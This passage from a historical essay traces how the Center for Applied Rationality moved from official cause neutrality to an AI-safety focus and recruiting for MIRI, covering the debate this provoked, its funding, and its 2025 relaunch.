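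MIRI kept LessWrong, but activity on the site declined. Around 2013, according to the EA Forum, Yudkowsky turned mainly to fiction and Scott Alexander moved most of his writing to his own blog. By 2015 activity was a fraction of what it had been. A full-time team, legally part of CFAR, relaunched the site on new software in late 2017. In 2021 the team took the name Lightcone Infrastructure and added other projects concerned with the rationality community and the future of humanity. In September 2025 CFAR suggested that people who wanted to support a rationality movement might donate to Lightcone, and made clear that Lightcone was a different organisation.

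Day-to-day control of LessWrong thus passed from Yudkowsky to people paid to work on the site. The site did not become less focused on AI, and AI posts surged in 2022 under the new team. Members who had wanted the site to be independent in 2011 had a good case about its credibility, but a change of management could not determine what people wanted to write about.

### CFAR turns to AI safety

CFAR's official neutrality lasted about four years. On 3 December 2016, Salamon (2016) announced in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* that CFAR would aim explicitly at AI safety. She said CFAR had been trying to find a simple, clear mission, and compared the change to the one the Singularity Institute went through under Muehlhauser.

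She wrote that CFAR cared a great deal about humanity's survival, and about AI safety in particular. She argued that progress on these depended more on how well people thought, alone and together, than on how many of them endorsed the cause, so CFAR could do the most good by improving the thinking of the fairly small groups already tackling existential risk. She listed AI researchers and graduate students, effective altruists choosing careers, and people fascinated by rationality itself. She asked readers who wanted to improve their own thinking whether they would rather have bad rationality skills or be killed by a scientist or policy-maker who had them.

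Salamon distinguished this from recruiting people to a set of opinions. She wrote that making AI safe was a research problem and that nobody yet had opinions that would solve it if others copied them. CFAR would teach general thinking skills, which she called "Brier boosting" after the Brier score, a measure of predictive accuracy, though a commenter pointed out that better forecasters have lower Brier scores. The argument is reasonable if the pupils already work on AI safety. It applies less well to students still choosing a career, who may be influenced more by the teacher's choice of examples, guests and friends than by any lesson.

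After talking to visitors at an open house, Salamon added that CFAR would keep investing in the wider rationality community and running some workshops with no direct connection to AI. In the comments she said that the ordinary workshops would get about as much development time as before, because an independent community of varied people improved the art of rationality and because CFAR still depended on workshop fees for part of its budget.

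Some readers welcomed the announcement. One thought CFAR had gained enough breadth from being a generalist and should now give up some of it to have a more direct effect. But a participant in that year's May workshop told CFAR they had been willing to attend partly because it was separate from MIRI, "or at least pretends to be separate" (the two shared staff and office space). This person fully supported rationality but was very sceptical of MIRI's work on AI and embarrassed by its public image. Another commenter, who thought AI safety was important, suggested leaving CFAR as it was and starting a new organisation for the AI work, much as Open Philanthropy had split off from GiveWell instead of replacing it.

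### What people had wanted from neutrality

Several people had told Salamon that they also considered AI safety incredibly important, and that this was why CFAR should stay neutral. They argued that an open focus on AI would put off people whom a general workshop might attract. Nine days after the announcement, she answered them by distinguishing the possible meanings of "cause neutrality".

She promised to keep some of them. CFAR would give students all the information they would want from their own point of view, including information it considered likely to mislead them. It would introduce them to skilled thinkers whatever those thinkers believed. It would also avoid any method that would work less well if students knew how it worked. That last promise is demanding, and would rule out any gateway that depended on people not noticing it.

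She would not promise that CFAR would serve every use of rationality equally or aim its workshops evenly at everyone, because it was too small. That is a fair reason to be selective, but CFAR was selecting participants for their likely effect on one problem when it could have selected them for variety.

A lawyer who worked on homelessness, and who had attended one of the 2011 camps, made the most thorough objection. He argued that neutrality protected the methods of rationality. If CFAR's leaders, students and friends nearly all thought AI was the most important cause, they would be tempted to discover and teach methods of reasoning that supported this view. They might also miss methods that only people with other interests would invent. He added that work on AI risk gave them little chance to find out if they were wrong. People working on global warming can check the temperature, and those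 working on nuclear proliferation can count warheads, but a layman cannot tell whether ten years of work on AI safety has achieved anything.

He did not mind CFAR running seminars for AI researchers. As an example, he supposed that CFAR could run four seminars a quarter. Specialising completely would mean holding all four for AI researchers, instead of two for them and two for the public. He thought that even for someone who cared only about AI, the two extra seminars would be worth less than what CFAR would lose by no longer meeting other kinds of people.

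His main opponent replied that counting seminars missed the benefit of a group whose members all know that the others are committed to AI safety. Such members can make plans that rely on one another, the opponent argued, which a publicly neutral organisation cannot offer, and if people missed a neutral one, somebody could found it. Galef was about to launch a small spin-off called Convergence, which one commenter welcomed while noting that its remit was specialised. At least two donors said they would stop giving to CFAR, and one of them promised to fund a neutral replacement more generously.

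The lawyer was also disappointed with the results. He had hoped that clear thinking would produce rationalist tycoons, mayors and Olympic athletes, whose success would attract more people to the project. Five years later he saw some happy families, an annual holiday party and a couple of research institutes. Others cited the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with existential risk, as a success. The physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn had both attended CFAR workshops before helping to found it, and its conference in Puerto Rico led to a $10 million pledge from Elon Musk for AI safety. This was a real achievement, but it rather supported the lawyer's complaint, since the best example of rationality training's success was again about AI.

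Other readers doubted that AI researchers needed CFAR. One argued that people who had mastered a hard field must already reason well, and that knowledge of the subject matters more than general thinking skills. Someone replied with a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was writing a textbook on judgment with a team of experts. They estimated that they would finish in about two years. One of them then recalled that about 40 per cent of similar teams had never finished, and that the rest had taken at least seven years. The team continued, and the book took eight more years. The story shows that experts can fail to apply what they know, but as another commenter noticed, these were experts on judgment, so it does little to support teaching the subject.

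Salamon was not satisfied with how she had explained the change. When Zolayvar (2016), in *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission*, invited discussion of that description, Salamon wished for a button to mark the question as wrong. She wrote that CFAR should be about "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk", but that she had not worked out how to say this clearly. The phrase is close to Yudkowsky's 2009 rule about ulterior motives, although it sounds contradictory.

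### Recruiting for MIRI

In 2015, a year before the announcement, CFAR had begun running specialised AI programmes, including a summer programme to find promising people for MIRI. A former staff member estimated that most of CFAR's effort between 2015 and 2018 went to other work, although staff at the ordinary workshops also looked for people who might suit MIRI.

CFAR and MIRI later ran joint workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists. MIRI paid the direct costs and lent researchers. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris wrote that he handled participant intake, taught classes on AI risk and did most of MIRI's technical interviews for engineers. The same MIRI employee could therefore help choose participants, teach them and later interview them for a job.

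Salamon reported that in one year of this period, staff spent about half of their workshop days educating potential AI researchers. This was close to the even split the lawyer had been willing to accept in 2016. In December 2019, CFAR's *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* offered to explain why its staff did so much recruiting and education for AI research and why they "wouldn't be happy doing only that".

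The workshops mostly stopped in 2020, partly because of the pandemic and partly because MIRI had ended the research programmes for which it needed to hire. Salamon wrote in 2021 that the end of those programmes was the main reason the joint workshops had not resumed. In 2022 she said that she had in practice been trying more to help MIRI recruit than to develop an art of rationality, and that the end of MIRI's hiring was also part of the reason she no longer ran the ordinary workshops at scale. She wished CFAR had chosen a more modest name, so that nobody would think it had the whole subject covered.

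### Starting again

In September 2025, CFAR announced two pilot workshops, for that November and January 2026. It now wanted people to call it "a" Center for Applied Rationality, to avoid seeming to be the only one. In late December, CFAR (2025) published a series of posts on what it had changed its mind about since 2020.

In the main post, Salamon told CFAR's supporters that a large majority of its donations from 2012 to 2020 had come from people concerned about AI risk, who gave "because CFAR recruited for MIRI" or because they expected it to help with AI in some other way. She wrote that her constant fear about AI at workshops in those years affected which participants interested her most. She looked for people with the mathematical or computing ability to work on AI safety, and for people likely to donate, organise or spread the community's culture. She was too tired to take much interest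 in people with other skills.

She wrote that the new CFAR does not work backwards from AI and does not aim to recruit people to AI safety or persuade them about policy. Its staff are all part-time so that they can close it without ruining anybody. If it cannot cover its costs on these terms, she plans to shut it down rather than return to the old ones.

The test is running again under better conditions, with mixed early results. The November workshop lost about $28,400, and CFAR expected to lose about $130,600 on four workshops in 2026, though it calculated that a workshop with 25 people paying full price would make a profit. It had enough money for about four months and hoped to raise $125,000 to $200,000. A later CFAR notice advertised a workshop from 30 September to 4 October 2026 and mentioned only the two pilots before it, which suggests that the programme was behind schedule.

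Duncan Sabien, who had worked at CFAR from 2015 to 2019 and directed its curriculum, distrusted the new start and advised people not to go. He wrote that some staff in his time had agendas, often undisclosed, that could come before participants' interests, although he thought more than 95 per cent of participants had no problem. He chose not to describe particular incidents, so outsiders can't judge how serious they were. But Salamon also reported that some instructors wanted something from their students that the students might not have known about.

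### Two readings of CFAR's history

All this could mean that the AI aim guided the work from the beginning, or that people who cared about both rationality and AI came to judge AI more urgent over the years. The two readings lead to different expectations.

| | If the AI aim was always in charge | If AI came to seem more urgent | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | AI donors dominate from the start | AI donors become more important over time | AI donors gave most of the donations in 2012–2020; no yearly breakdown |
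| Curriculum | Classes chosen to serve AI from the start | General at first, more AI later | Ordinary workshops stayed general; separate AI programmes from 2015 |
| Admissions | AI talent preferred from the start | Preference appears later | Salamon weighed AI in admissions before 2016 |
| MIRI stops hiring | Workshops lose their purpose | Workshops can continue | Workshops mostly stopped, partly because of the pandemic |

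The funding evidence favours the first reading, with some qualifications. By June 2022 CFAR had apparently received more than $3.5 million from Open Philanthropy, $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $300,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, or about $5.4 million in all. Open Philanthropy made its first large grant, of $1,035,000, mainly because it believed the workshops strengthened people's connections with effective altruism, and it gave the same main reason when it renewed its support with another $1 million. It noted CFAR's particular interest in finding people to work on AI, but this was not its main reason for giving.

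Students paid a good deal too. CFAR counts about 1,900 attendances at its longer programmes, so fees could have brought in at most

1,900 × $3,900 ≈ $7.4 million.

The true figure must be much lower, because CFAR gave financial aid and ran some programmes free. Still, people were buying a lot of rationality training. Many of the buyers were effective altruists who hoped it would help them do more good, and Salamon thinks this made them less likely to object to the price.

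The first reading fits the evidence on admissions even better. Salamon recalled that AI remained a substantial motive for her after CFAR dropped it from its official programme, and that it influenced whom she admitted. It was also why she tried to keep control of the organisation. She had started working on AI risk in 2008, when by her estimate about five people worked on it full-time, so she already saw it as urgent before 2012. Between 2012 and 2016, the main change was in how openly CFAR acknowledged this concern. The second reading may be true of some of her colleagues, but Galef and Smith, the two founders known to have wanted a neutral organisation, are not known to have changed their minds.

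Salamon's recollections deserve some caution because she has turned against her old approach, and people who do that often make their past sound more single-minded than it was. She was also one of several people running CFAR, and she did not think Galef shared her motive.

The curriculum is the hardest part of the record to reconcile with the first reading. The 2012 camps, still legally part of the institute, included a class or two on AI safety, but the ordinary workshops that followed had none, even after 2016. Salamon wanted Bayes' theorem taught partly because she thought people needed it to follow the argument about AI. But almost any course on reasoning would include it, and one reader told her that a short story about postage stamps had convinced him AI was dangerous when he knew nothing about Bayes.

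The relaunch provides better evidence. About two thirds of the material in the new workshops comes from the old ones, including almost all of the more memorable classes. If CFAR had designed its classes to lead people to AI, it would have had to replace most of them once it gave up that aim.
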